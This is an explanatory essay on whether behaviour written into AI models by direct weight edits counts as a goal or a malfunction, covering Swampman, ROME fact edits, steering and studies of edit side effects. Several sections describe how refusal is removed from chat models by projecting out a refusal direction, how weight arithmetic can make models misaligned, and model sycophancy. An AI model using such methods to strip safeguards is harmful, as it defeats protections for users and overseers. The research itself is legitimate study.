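# Goals and malfunctions in AI models changed by direct weight edits

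## What a weight edit is and why the missing history matters

A weight edit is a change to a trained AI model's parameters that someone computes and writes in directly, without training the model on the new behaviour. Engineers use such edits to correct a fact, stop a model from refusing requests, or give it a new habit. The result can look just like something the model learned, but it has a different history. That difference matters on several well-known philosophical theories of purpose, under which a state counts as a goal only if some past process selected or reinforced it for its effects. On rival theories, only how the system works now matters. Anyone judging an edited model therefore needs to know whether its new behaviour expresses a goal, a malfunction or neither, and whether the missing history affects the answer.

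People who attribute a model's behavior to a goal will look for other ways the model might pursue the same outcome, while people who attribute it to a malfunction will look for the part that fails.

### Weights, training and selection

A neural network is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The networks that Kundu trained on Atari games in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) have 13,586 weights each, and even a small language model has hundreds of millions. When a network runs, it combines its input with the weights layer by layer, producing intermediate results called activations. Activations change with every input, while weights change only when training or an editor alters them. No single location holds a given fact or habit, which is why *A Philosophy of Model Editing* (ICLR Blogposts) contrasts editing a network with updating a database record.

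Training finds the weights. A language model receives part of a text and predicts the next word, and a formula, the loss, scores how far the prediction fell from the word that actually came next. The training procedure then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. In symbols, each step of this gradient descent is

s → s − η∇L

where s is the full set of weights, L the loss, ∇L the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers repeat the step a great many times, each time on a random sample of the data. Later they often continue on narrower material, which they call fine-tuning.

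People often liken gradient descent to natural selection because changes last when they lower the loss. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that the comparison is literal, because gradient descent meets his three conditions for cumulative selection: a system's features vary, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the ones just before it. In his account, the random samples make the weights vary. Weights with a high loss produce large gradients and soon change again, while weights near an optimum barely move. A small learning rate η keeps each setting close to the previous one.

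One objection to treating training as selection is that mutations in nature are random and gradient steps are not. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which also treats training as a form of artificial selection, calls this the crucial disanalogy. Arthur answers that selective breeding steers variation too, and biologists still count it as selection. A mathematical result in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) also narrows the gap. The paper considers a single network whose weights mutate at random, where the probability of accepting each mutation depends on its effect on the loss. For small mutations, this process amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. Averaged over many runs, it is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly mutations that raise the loss are rejected.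 The equivalence concerns the path that the weights take. Ordinary gradient descent still never tries out rival variants and discards the losers, so a philosopher who thinks that selection requires actual competitors can still deny that training is selection.

After training, a model's weights are what they are partly because of how earlier versions of them affected the loss. Changes made by a direct weight edit don't have this history. *Steer2Edit* (2026), for instance, calculates each weight change from a closed formula, with no training step. In one of Kundu's experiments, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of a network that could not drive a simulated car up a hill and replied with a list of corrections. With these corrections and no practice, the network's success rate rose from 0% to 100% over 1,024 attempts.

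### Dispositions, goals, functions and malfunctions

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whatever explains it. A thermostat has a disposition to switch the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees. Describing it this way doesn't require any view about purposes.

A goal is a state that directs a system's behaviour towards an outcome. One of the simplest candidates is a thermostat's setting, which steers the room towards 19 degrees and corrects for the heat lost when someone opens a window. Norbert Wiener and colleagues held in 1943 that goal-directed behaviour, in animals and machines alike, is nothing more than "purpose controlled by feed-back". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces the later history of this view. Many philosophers think a goal requires more than feedback, but they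 disagree about what else it requires.

The standard example of a function is the heart's pumping of blood. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but that is a by-product. There are several ways to explain this difference. Pumping is the heart's selected function if past hearts survived and spread because they pumped. It is the heart's causal-role function if pumping is what the heart currently contributes to the body's capacity to supply its tissues with oxygen. Artifacts can also have an intended function, which is the effect their makers or users mean them to have. For example, the makers of a thermostat mean it to hold a room at a steady temperature.

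A malfunction is a failure to do what a thing is supposed to do, as when a heart with a hole in its inner wall circulates too little blood. Malfunction therefore requires a standard that the thing can fall short of. The thing's dispositions alone don't provide one, because they are only what it tends to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland, which can have the function of secreting melatonin even if it is unable to secrete any.

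Historical accounts take the standard from the past. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z when Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Later versions refer explicitly to selection, which need not be evolutionary: some philosophers count learning and conditioning, and Justin Garson would count any process that retains some variants over others, even without copying. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the idea to language models using the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped, in the past, to create or reinforce the disposition that now produces it. Structural accounts leave out the past. In 1975, Robert Cummins argued that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger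 system. He accepted that, on this view, the heart with the hole does not malfunction but simply lacks the function of circulating enough blood. The feedback view of goals is also structural, so a person can reject Cummins's view of hearts and still be a structuralist about goals. David Papineau, who defends a historical theory of representation, acknowledges that he has to overcome the intuition that what a system represents surely depends on its present structure and not on where it came from.

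### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson challenged that intuition with a story. He is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to go on writing his philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference.

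Davidson still thought the two differed. In his view, the replica cannot recognise his friends, since it never met them. Its word "house" means nothing, since it never learned the word by encountering houses or people who talked about them. It has no thoughts at first, though Davidson allowed that it would acquire the history it lacks over time.

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan compares Davidson's Swampman with a duplicate she had imagined in 1984. Such a creature has no history of individual learning, which was Davidson's concern, and no evolutionary history, which mattered more to Millikan. She concludes that the problem extends beyond Swampman's thoughts to his organs, which work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests, because nothing settles what they are for. If that is right, Swampman has no goals and cannot malfunction. Shea's milder position, which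 *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents to machine learning readers, is that a new Swampman would have no settled representational content straight away. Many philosophers find all of this incredible and treat Swampman as a counterexample to historical accounts, though defenders of those accounts have replies.

An edited model is a far less extreme case than Swampman. Training shaped nearly all of it, and only one disposition lacks that history, so Millikan's verdict on Swampman does not automatically apply. Swampman has no parts with selected functions, so nothing in it can fail to perform one. If training counts as selection, an edited model has many parts that were selected for their effects, and an edit may well stop one of them from performing its function.

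A weight edit also differs from Swampman, whom lightning created by accident, because an editor chose the change for what it would do. That gives the resulting disposition an intended function from the start. Kundu describes a network that had an intended function without any training. Working from the rules of Go on a nine-by-nine board, Claude wrote out all 1,480,274 of the network's parameters without running it once beforehand. The network beat each of three trained, fairly weak opponents in 85% to 94% of 128 games. It had no part with a learning history, like Swampman, but it was made for the purpose of winning at Go.

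### Two models with identical weights

Suppose two groups start from the same trained language model, and each wants it to steer conversations about travel towards trains. One group fine-tunes the model on examples until it does this. The other calculates a change to the weights and applies it directly. By chance, both end up with exactly the same weights. Call the two models the trained twin and the edited twin.

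From then on the twins respond identically to every input, apart from any randomness in how they pick words, and their activations match throughout. Someone could find out which is which only from the groups' records, because no experiment on the models would distinguish them. It matters that the second group arrived at its numbers by chance. If it had copied them from the trained twin, the edit would have carried over the results of a selection process, and the contrast in history would be much less clear.

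On a structural account, the trained twin cannot have a goal that the edited twin lacks, because the two share every property relevant to such an account. On a historical account it could, because training strengthened the habit in the trained twin because of its effect on the loss, and nothing comparable happened in the edited twin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who hold historical theories of mental content tend to accept a similar conclusion, that two physical replicas can differ in what their mental states refer to.

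A sceptic can argue that a difference in goals doesn't matter if it never shows in anything the twins do. A defender of history can reply that a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even if no laboratory can distinguish it from a real one. The sceptic can answer that money is a convention, whereas a goal is meant to explain what moves a system to act. Whether history matters depends largely on what the word "goal" is being used for. A model's origins add nothing to predictions of its behaviour once the weights are known, but the weights may not be enough to judge that it has gone wrong, since they record what the model does and not what it ought to do.

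It is also possible that neither twin has a goal, and that a habit of mentioning trains is more like a reflex. A history of training would not by itself turn the habit into a goal. Hearts, for example, have a long history of selection, but people don't usually think they have goals of their own.

We assume exactly identical twins, but real pairs will differ, partly for mathematical reasons. In a language model, each block of a layer takes an incoming activation x and outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is the block's own contribution. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that fine-tuning the block changes F but not x, while steering, which changes the activations directly, acts on the whole sum after the block. The two methods can therefore express different functions.

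The closest thing to a real pair comes from *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026). In this study, strong AI models edited the weights of a 494-million-parameter language model to make it do six small tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. Each editor had sixteen worked examples and could run the smaller model at most fifty times, and the set-up blocked gradients and training loops. Before any edits, the small model scored between 0% and 3% when given only the question. In the runs they finished, two of the editors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, raised the average score to 88.5% and 90.4% respectively. Four kinds of gradient training on the same examples reached between 86.5% and 88.2%. When unfinished runs are included, Opus 5.5's average drops to 80.5%, so editing did not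 fully match training.

The edited and fine-tuned models look nearly the same on the original prompts, but a typical edit by Fable 5.1 changed 8,512 weights, while full fine-tuning changed all of them. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13% for Fable 5.1's edits and to 48% for one of the fine-tuning methods.

Two edits with the same purpose can change a model in different ways. Kundu repeated an earlier experiment in which GPT-6 Astra improved a small model's mathematics by removing an internal direction that made it loop. Claude achieved a similar gain on the same model by adjusting only its output stage. So anyone who compares a real edited model with a fine-tuned one, and feels that only the fine-tuned one has a goal, may be reacting to a difference in structure. The imaginary twins have the same structure, which leaves only their history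 to argue about.

### The order of the questions

People who disagree about goals can still agree about what an editor did and what happened as a result, so anyone judging a case does best to establish those facts before choosing between theories.

1. Find out what the editor did to the weights: which numbers changed, by what method, and where the new values came from.
2. Measure what the edit changed in the model's behaviour and what it left alone, including under wordings and conditions that the editor never tried.
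3. Trace the history of the disposition. An edit may draw on structure that training put there, and selection may also act on the disposition afterwards.
4. Put those facts to each account in turn, asking what selection, the editor's intentions and the model's present organisation each imply.
5. Then decide between goal, malfunction and neither, and name the account on which the verdict rests.

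## Identifying what was done to the weights

The best evidence of an edit is the editor's record of the calculation. Without one, someone who has both the original and the edited model can subtract one set of weights from the other. The difference, ΔW, shows which numbers changed and by how much, and its pattern often suggests which method was used. But a simple pattern can also come from training. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, trains only a small, simply structured correction to each block of weights, so its results can resemble a calculated edit.

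Many edits change a layer's output in one of three ways: they remove part of it, add something to it for certain inputs, or add something to it for every input.

### Three operations on one layer

A layer's basic step is to multiply its input by a grid of weights, a matrix. Take a tiny layer with two inputs, two outputs and the matrix

W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

Each row produces one output number. For the input (1, 1), the top row gives 2 + 1 = 3 and the bottom row gives 1 + 3 = 4, so the layer outputs (3, 4). Layers in language models do the same with thousands of numbers. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some feature or behaviour varies. In this example, let the direction be r = (1, 0), which is the first output number.

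To remove r, an editor projects it out:

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and rrᵀ picks out the part of an output that lies along r. The result is W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 3]]. The input (1, 1) now yields (0, 4) instead of (3, 4), and no input can give this layer's output a component along r.

To insert a response, an editor adds a matrix ukᵀ to a layer's weights, where k is the input that should trigger the change (the key) and u is the vector to add to the layer's output. With k = (1, 0) and u = (0, 5), the weights change from [[2, 1], [1, 3]] to [[2, 1], [6, 3]]. The output for k changes from (2, 1) to (2, 6), while the input (0, 1) still gives (1, 3) because it has no overlap with k. The output for any other input changes in proportion to its overlap with k, so the output for (0.2, 1) changes by only (0, 1). The matrix ukᵀ is called rank-one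 because a single pair of vectors defines all of it.

The last operation adds a steering vector to the bias. A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, and the bias is a fixed list of numbers that many layers add after multiplying the input by the weights. This edit shifts the layer's output by the same vector for every input. The table compares the three edits, with a steering vector of (0, 5) and a bias that starts at zero.

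| Input | Original output | r projected out | ukᵀ inserted | (0, 5) added to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 8) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 9) | (3, 9) |

The insertion and the bias change give the same result on two of the three inputs, so someone who tested only those two would not know which edit the layer had received.

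Projection removes something the layer used to do, so a trained part may have stopped performing its function. Insertion adds a response to particular circumstances. A bias change adds the same push in all circumstances, even where it is useless, and unlike a thermostat, it doesn't by itself correct for anything. These descriptions apply to a single layer, however, and later layers may react to a constant push differently in different contexts. Removing a signal can also uncover behaviour that the edit didn't change. For example, when a model stops refusing and starts answering, the skill in its answers comes from its earlier training.

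Anyone working backwards from ΔW can confuse a projection with an insertion, because both are rank-one changes. Multiplying out the projection formula gives W − r(Wᵀr)ᵀ, which is an insertion with u = −r and k = Wᵀr = (2, 1). The layer's existing weights fix k in a projection, so that the edit cancels exactly what the layer would have written along r, whereas in an insertion the editor can choose k and u separately. Comparing k with Wᵀu therefore helps distinguish the two.

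### Inserting a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), the classic insertion method. ROME changes a single fact, so that a model might place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran the model on a prompt normally, then again with noise added to the subject's name, which tends to make it answer incorrectly. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal activation to its normal value. If restoring an activation brings back the right answer, the answer depends on information that passes through that activation. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token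 of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers work like a look-up table, with the subject as the key and its stored properties as the value.

ROME writes a new entry into that table. To find the key k*, the editor places the subject's name after random snippets of text and averages the activations that reach the block's second matrix at the end of the name. To find the value v*, the editor uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that, when substituted for the block's real output, makes the model give the new answer. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The search adjusts only this vector, not the weights, but it raises the question of whether computing an edit can itself be a form of selection.

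The editor then calculates the new matrix in one step:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the desired output and the current one. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ shifts the edit away from directions common among those keys. The denominator scales the change so that k* retrieves exactly v*. In the tiny layer, setting C = I, k* = (1, 0) and v* = (2, 6) gives Λ = (0, 5), which is the insertion in the table.

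In a test on 10,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 99.8% of the time after ROME edits, up from 22.2% before them. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6%, so they argued for ROME based on how it handled paraphrases and unrelated facts.

Later work has mostly challenged the interpretation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared how strongly a layer responded in the restoration test with how well edits to that layer worked. Adding the restoration results to the choice of layer explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success. A successful edit to a layer may therefore not be good evidence that the layer held the original fact.

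An edited model also may not have acquired a fact. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also treat Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, and it should handle synonyms. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that models edited with ROME scored much lower on these symmetry and synonym tests than on the edited statement.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine of ROME's successors with negation. For example, they edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then asked them to complete a sentence saying what it was not. On one widely used set of facts, the edited Llama 3 model gave the new answer to 96% to 98% of ordinary prompts and still gave it to 67% to 77% of negated ones. Even edits that stated the negative ("is not English") usually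 made the model say English. Edited models also had trouble with true-or-false questions. A Qwen model edited with one of the methods, MEMIT, scored 93.4% on completing the edited facts but 37.3% on judging whether the same statements were true.

The failure was less uniform than Liu and colleagues suggest. On another of their four datasets, Llama 3 gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. Unedited language models can also handle negation poorly, which may explain part of the problem. Still, the safest description of many such edits is that they tie a name to a word. A claim that an edit gave a model a new belief or goal needs evidence beyond the editor's prompt.

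ROME edits leave a recognisable trace. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of the change can help identify the edited layer, and how the altered matrix can help identify the kind of relation the edit concerned.

### Removing refusal

Fine-tuning teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal removal, also called abliteration, is a weight edit that stops a model from writing to the direction its refusals depend on. It applies the projection described above to a trained model.

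The main evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction that controlled refusal. Erasing it from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Erasing a direction might stop refusals simply by damaging the model, but damage would not explain why adding it causes them. They also made the erasure permanent with a rank-one weight edit and reported that the edit had little effect on other capabilities.

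The word "single" in their title now looks too strong. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the assumption that the model was a person. Each category had its own direction. Any two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Removing the direction for safety refusals largely eliminated those refusals, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories.

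Whichever direction Joad and colleagues added, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the proportions were much the same. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details. They traced this to a core of internal features that all the categories share, along with features specific to each style. Adding a single direction can therefore produce refusals of every kind, but this does not show that a single mechanism causes them all.

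According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues distinguished a direction for refusing from one that represents a request's harmfulness. In Zhao's experiments, a prompt could trick a model into answering while its activations still marked the request as harmful. If removing refusal through weight edits works similarly, an edited model may still detect harm but fail to act on it, which is a more specific fault than losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Those experiments used deceptive prompts, not weight edits, so this would need checking in the edited model.

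Later training can restore a behavior that an edit removed while leaving the edit almost intact in the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed refusal from five models and then gave them ordinary further training. The edit had cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. After one kind of training the rate rose back to 61%, yet across all their experiments training reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights. The models had begun refusing by some route that bypassed the edit. Someone who inspected only the weights might therefore wrongly conclude that the model still did not refuse.

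### Making a steering vector permanent

Researchers usually find a steering vector by averaging a model's activations when it shows a behaviour and subtracting the average when it doesn't. They can then add the vector to the activations each time the model runs. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to changing the layer's bias from b to b + mv, where v is the steering vector and m its strength. A weight matrix alone cannot have this effect, because it turns an input of all zeros into an output of all zeros. For that reason, Glass and colleagues say that a constant vector cannot be built into the weight matrices. This is compatible with the bias edit, because biases are parameters separate from the weight matrices. However, many current language models have no biases in the relevant layers, so an editor would have to add them.

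*Steer2Edit* starts from a steering vector and ends up with a different operation. It breaks the model into small components and gives each one a rank-one change that writes only along the steering direction. It also makes the change largest for inputs on which the component already writes most strongly along that direction. These two requirements fix the form of the edit, and with a little algebra it becomes

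W′ = (I + c·v̂v̂ᵀ)W

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one and c is a number for that component. When c = −1, this is exactly the projection that removes a direction. Values between −1 and 0 weaken the component's output along the direction, and positive values amplify it. In the tiny layer, with v̂ = (1, 0) and c = 1, the input (1, 1) yields (6, 4) instead of (3, 4).

Rescaling of this kind cannot add something that was absent. The input (1, −2) gives the output (0, −5) for every value of c, because there is nothing along v̂ to multiply. Glass and colleagues likewise note that amplification in general strengthens a feature only where the feature is already present. A disposition produced this way is therefore an exaggerated or weakened version of something the component was already doing.

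*Steer2Edit* sets the strength of each component's edit using the similarity g between the component's average output and the steering vector. It leaves a component unedited if the size of g is below a threshold, and otherwise edits it in proportion to the excess, keeping the sign of g. If the threshold is 0.2 and the scaling factor 0.3, a component with g = 0.5 gets an edit of strength (0.5 − 0.2)/0.3 = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets none. At the same level of general performance, the edits did 17.2% better than the best ordinary steering method at making models refuse disguised harmful requests, 9.8% better on truthfulness and 12.2% better at shortening the models' reasoning. The edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly to a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over many layers.

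Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, combine a constant push with one that depends on the input. They train a separate classifier to score how strongly an activation x expresses a concept, using the formula xᵀQx + qᵀx plus a constant. The score rises fastest in the direction 2Qx + q, which changes with x. Steering by α times this amount is equivalent to replacing the layer's weights and bias with

W_new = (I + 2αQ)W and b_new = (I + 2αQ)b + αq

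If Q is zero, only the bias changes, so the edit is an ordinary steering vector. If q is zero and 2αQ = −rrᵀ, the edit is a projection. In most real cases, part of the change is the same for every input and part depends on the input. Zhu and Khalili also prove that a score more complicated than this quadratic one would give a push that no fixed change to a linear layer could reproduce.

Zhu and Khalili tested whether it mattered that the push varied with the input by replacing it with its average. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2's combined score for truthful and informative answers fell from 20.4 to 13.5. That is close to the 13.3 of a simpler classifier with a constant push, so the gain over that classifier came from adapting to the input. The practical advantage is fairly small, however, because a plain difference of averages scored 18.8. They also acknowledge that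 an input-dependent push on a block's whole output generally can't be folded exactly into one layer, because each block passes its incoming activation straight through.

### Adding and subtracting trained weights

Weight arithmetic derives the direction of an edit from the weights themselves. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger make two small fine-tunes of a model, one trained to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite. They subtract the second model's weights from the first's, then add a multiple of the difference to a model, or subtract it to reduce the behaviour. Taking the difference cancels much of what the two fine-tunes have in common. For example, if both training runs raise a weight by 0.3 because they teach the same answer format, that change disappears from the difference.

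Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to deliberately make models misaligned. Its effects often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than those of activation steering, before general abilities began to suffer. When fine-tuning on a task made a model more sycophantic or too ready to answer harmful requests, the method partly reversed the change while keeping the task gains. They also compared the weight changes from other training runs with an "evil" direction and found preliminary signs that a close match can reveal misalignment that testing has missed.

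This is a borderline case of a weight edit. Nobody trains the final model on the behaviour, but the numbers added to its weights come from copies that were trained on it. A record that says only "edited directly" would omit that training, which matters most to a historical account. The resulting ΔW may also be spread across many weights, as in ordinary fine-tuning, so inspecting it may not reveal that anyone edited the weights arithmetically.

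### Programs that calculate an edit

In *WeightCode* (2026), Li, Cui and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that read a network's weights and information about a task, and calculate new weights without gradient training. The finished network runs without Claude. The networks were all small and none was a large language model, but the edits are unusually easy to understand.

One network translated commands in a simple artificial language into actions. Its training included "jump" only by itself, and it got every longer command containing the word wrong. The program moved the network's internal representation of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added the weights needed to output the action for "jump". Changing 257 weights raised accuracy on the longer commands to 99.8%. The network could already combine other verbs with other words, so the edit only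 had to extend that ability to "jump".

Another case comes closer to what people ordinarily call a goal. A simulated agent had been trained to go to a named object, but not to pick anything up. From eight demonstrations, Claude wrote a program that made "pick up" partly equivalent to "go to" inside the network. It also turned idle units into a detector for the named object, which triggered the pick-up action when the object was directly in front of the agent. The agent still relied on its trained ability to navigate to reach the object. It succeeded in 98.4% of its new tasks, including many with objects that the demonstrations had not covered. A written rule based on the inserted parts correctly predicted success or failure in all 2,000 episodes that Li and colleagues checked.

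The programs can also insert conditions that are sharper than a rank-one edit allows. One image classifier performed badly on noisy pictures, so a program rewrote a few little-used units as gates. If p measures how far an activation lies in the direction that noise pushes it, each gate computes

GELU(s(p − t)) − GELU(s(p − t) − K)

GELU is a standard function that is close to zero for negative numbers and passes larger positive ones through almost unchanged. The gate therefore stays near zero while p is below the threshold t, then rises at a rate set by s and levels off at K. Its output controls how much of the noise the network subtracts. The main gate opened for 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. The gain disappeared when Li and colleagues removed all the gates. Holding the gates open lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 points, which confirms that the condition was useful.

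Copying ten such edits to classifiers with the same design but separate training produced no average gain, while rerunning the programs that had calculated the edits preserved 83% to 110% of the original gain. The effect of a given ΔW therefore depends on the network that receives it. The record should also include how the editor chose the final version. Li and colleagues allowed Claude up to eight checks of its candidates and kept the one that performed best without harming old abilities, so the measured effects helped determine the final edit.

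### When there is no direction to edit

Some dispositions are obvious in a model's behaviour even though no one can find a direction for them. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions and then challenged their answers, for instance by asking "Are you sure?". When their first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases.

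The researchers then looked for a direction in the activations just before the second answer that would separate the cases where a model gave in from those where it held firm. They scored each candidate direction by the probability that it ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions they had not used to find the directions, the scores for the two models were 0.582 and 0.548, below the minimum of 0.70 they had set in advance for a usable direction. Their earlier scores were higher, at 0.81 in a pilot study of one model and 0.71 in the other, but they had calculated those on the same examples they used to find the directions.

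The pilot had about 30 times as many dimensions as examples, so a difference of averages could separate almost any labelling of its own data. The procedure could detect a real difference, since it scored a perfect 1.000 at detecting whether a user had pushed back at all. No direction passed the test, so Aamir and Bin Adil followed their plan and did not try to remove one. They looked only for a single straight direction at one point in the processing of two small models, so the result may differ in larger models or at other points.

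In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports almost the opposite for a related behaviour, deferring to a user's mistaken opinion. He traced it to the strongest directions of one weight matrix in ten of eleven open models. Weakening the dominant direction made the model less sycophantic, and amplifying it caused sycophancy in response to neutral prompts. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because giving in to a challenge may work differently from agreeing with an opinion, and Noël also describes models that store sycophancy in a distributed form. Weight arithmetic doesn't depend on finding a direction in the activations, so it may still be able to change such a disposition. But if nobody can locate a part that produces the behaviour, claiming that a particular part has malfunctioned will require other evidence.

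## Measuring what the edit changed and what it left alone

Knowing which weights an editor changed is not enough to determine what the edited model is disposed to do. Suppose a model stops refusing to write phishing emails. It may no longer recognise phishing as harmful, it may recognise the harm but no longer judge it wrong, or it may still judge it wrong and write the email anyway. Counting refusals cannot distinguish between these dispositions.

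### Intended changes and side effects

An intended change is one the editor set out to make, and a side effect is any other change that the edit causes. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, express the difference in a formula. Let f(x) be the original model's answer to an input x, f*(x) the edited model's answer, and X the set of inputs that the editor wants to affect. The edit should produce the target answers inside X and satisfy

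f*(x) = f(x) for every x outside X

Any input outside X on which the two models differ is evidence of a side effect. The boundary of X depends on the editor's aim. An answer about explosives is an intended change if the editor wanted the model to answer every chemistry question, but a side effect if the editor only wanted it to stop refusing harmless ones. A judge should therefore ask for a statement of the aim written before the tests, since an editor can otherwise claim that any unexpected but welcome result was intended.

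A judge can find out what kind of change took place by measuring the model at several points between input and action. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations. If the probe still works after the edit, the information is still there. Direct questions, such as whether an action is wrong, test the model's judgment, and requests for help test what it does.

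| Information in the activations | Answers to direct questions | Behaviour | Likely description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Changed | Change in the route to action only |
| Intact | Changed | Changed or not | Change in judgment |
| Missing | Changed | Changed or not | Loss of knowledge |

The table is only a guide, because a probe can succeed on information the model no longer uses, and a model can answer a direct question correctly without relying on that answer when it acts.

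### Optimism after refusal removal

People who publish models without refusals often present the edit as affecting only refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with a task unrelated to refusing. A model played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate transcript, and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the following week. The study used 60 shares from the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks and asked for each decision five times, giving 5,400 decisions per model. It tested two model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, each in its original form and with refusals removed, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

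The original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions. The edit had no refusals to remove here, so any difference between a model and its edited version is a side effect.

| Change after refusal removal | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
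| Words of doubt per 100 words of that criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Choice of the shortest time horizon, one week | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

The rise in optimism is the firmest result. Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data, and the 95% intervals, 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, are well above zero. Both versions of each model were given the same material, so the Polish market's rise during most of the period can't explain the difference between them. The edited models were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

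The result for confidence is weaker than "opposite directions" suggests. Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01, although the share of its decisions at or below 0.6 confidence rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. His registered prediction, about confidence of 0.45 or lower, failed because the models' confidence was almost never that low.

These results suggest a change in the models' judgment, or at least in how the models report it. They were given the same evidence before and after the edit, and they still followed the instructions. Every answer had the right format, and Qwen's scores on the other instruction-following checks did not change. No version could predict the market, so the edit did not add or remove any visible skill. But the test cannot distinguish a model that now expects higher prices from one that now prefers positive answers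 of any kind. Fafuła acknowledges this and suggests tests outside finance.

Stated confidence is also a poor guide to how firmly a model decides. When asked for the same decision again, every version changed its answer only 5% to 9% of the time. The edited Gemma expressed less confidence than the original but was just as consistent.

A refusal mechanism might make a model generally cautious even when it doesn't refuse, in which case the extra optimism would be a milder form of the intended change. Fafuła counters that lifting a restraint should have raised confidence in both families. This is reasonable but not decisive, because a model could become less cautious in its recommendations without reporting higher confidence in them. Either way, an editor who wanted only to stop refusals did not intend to change the model's investment advice.

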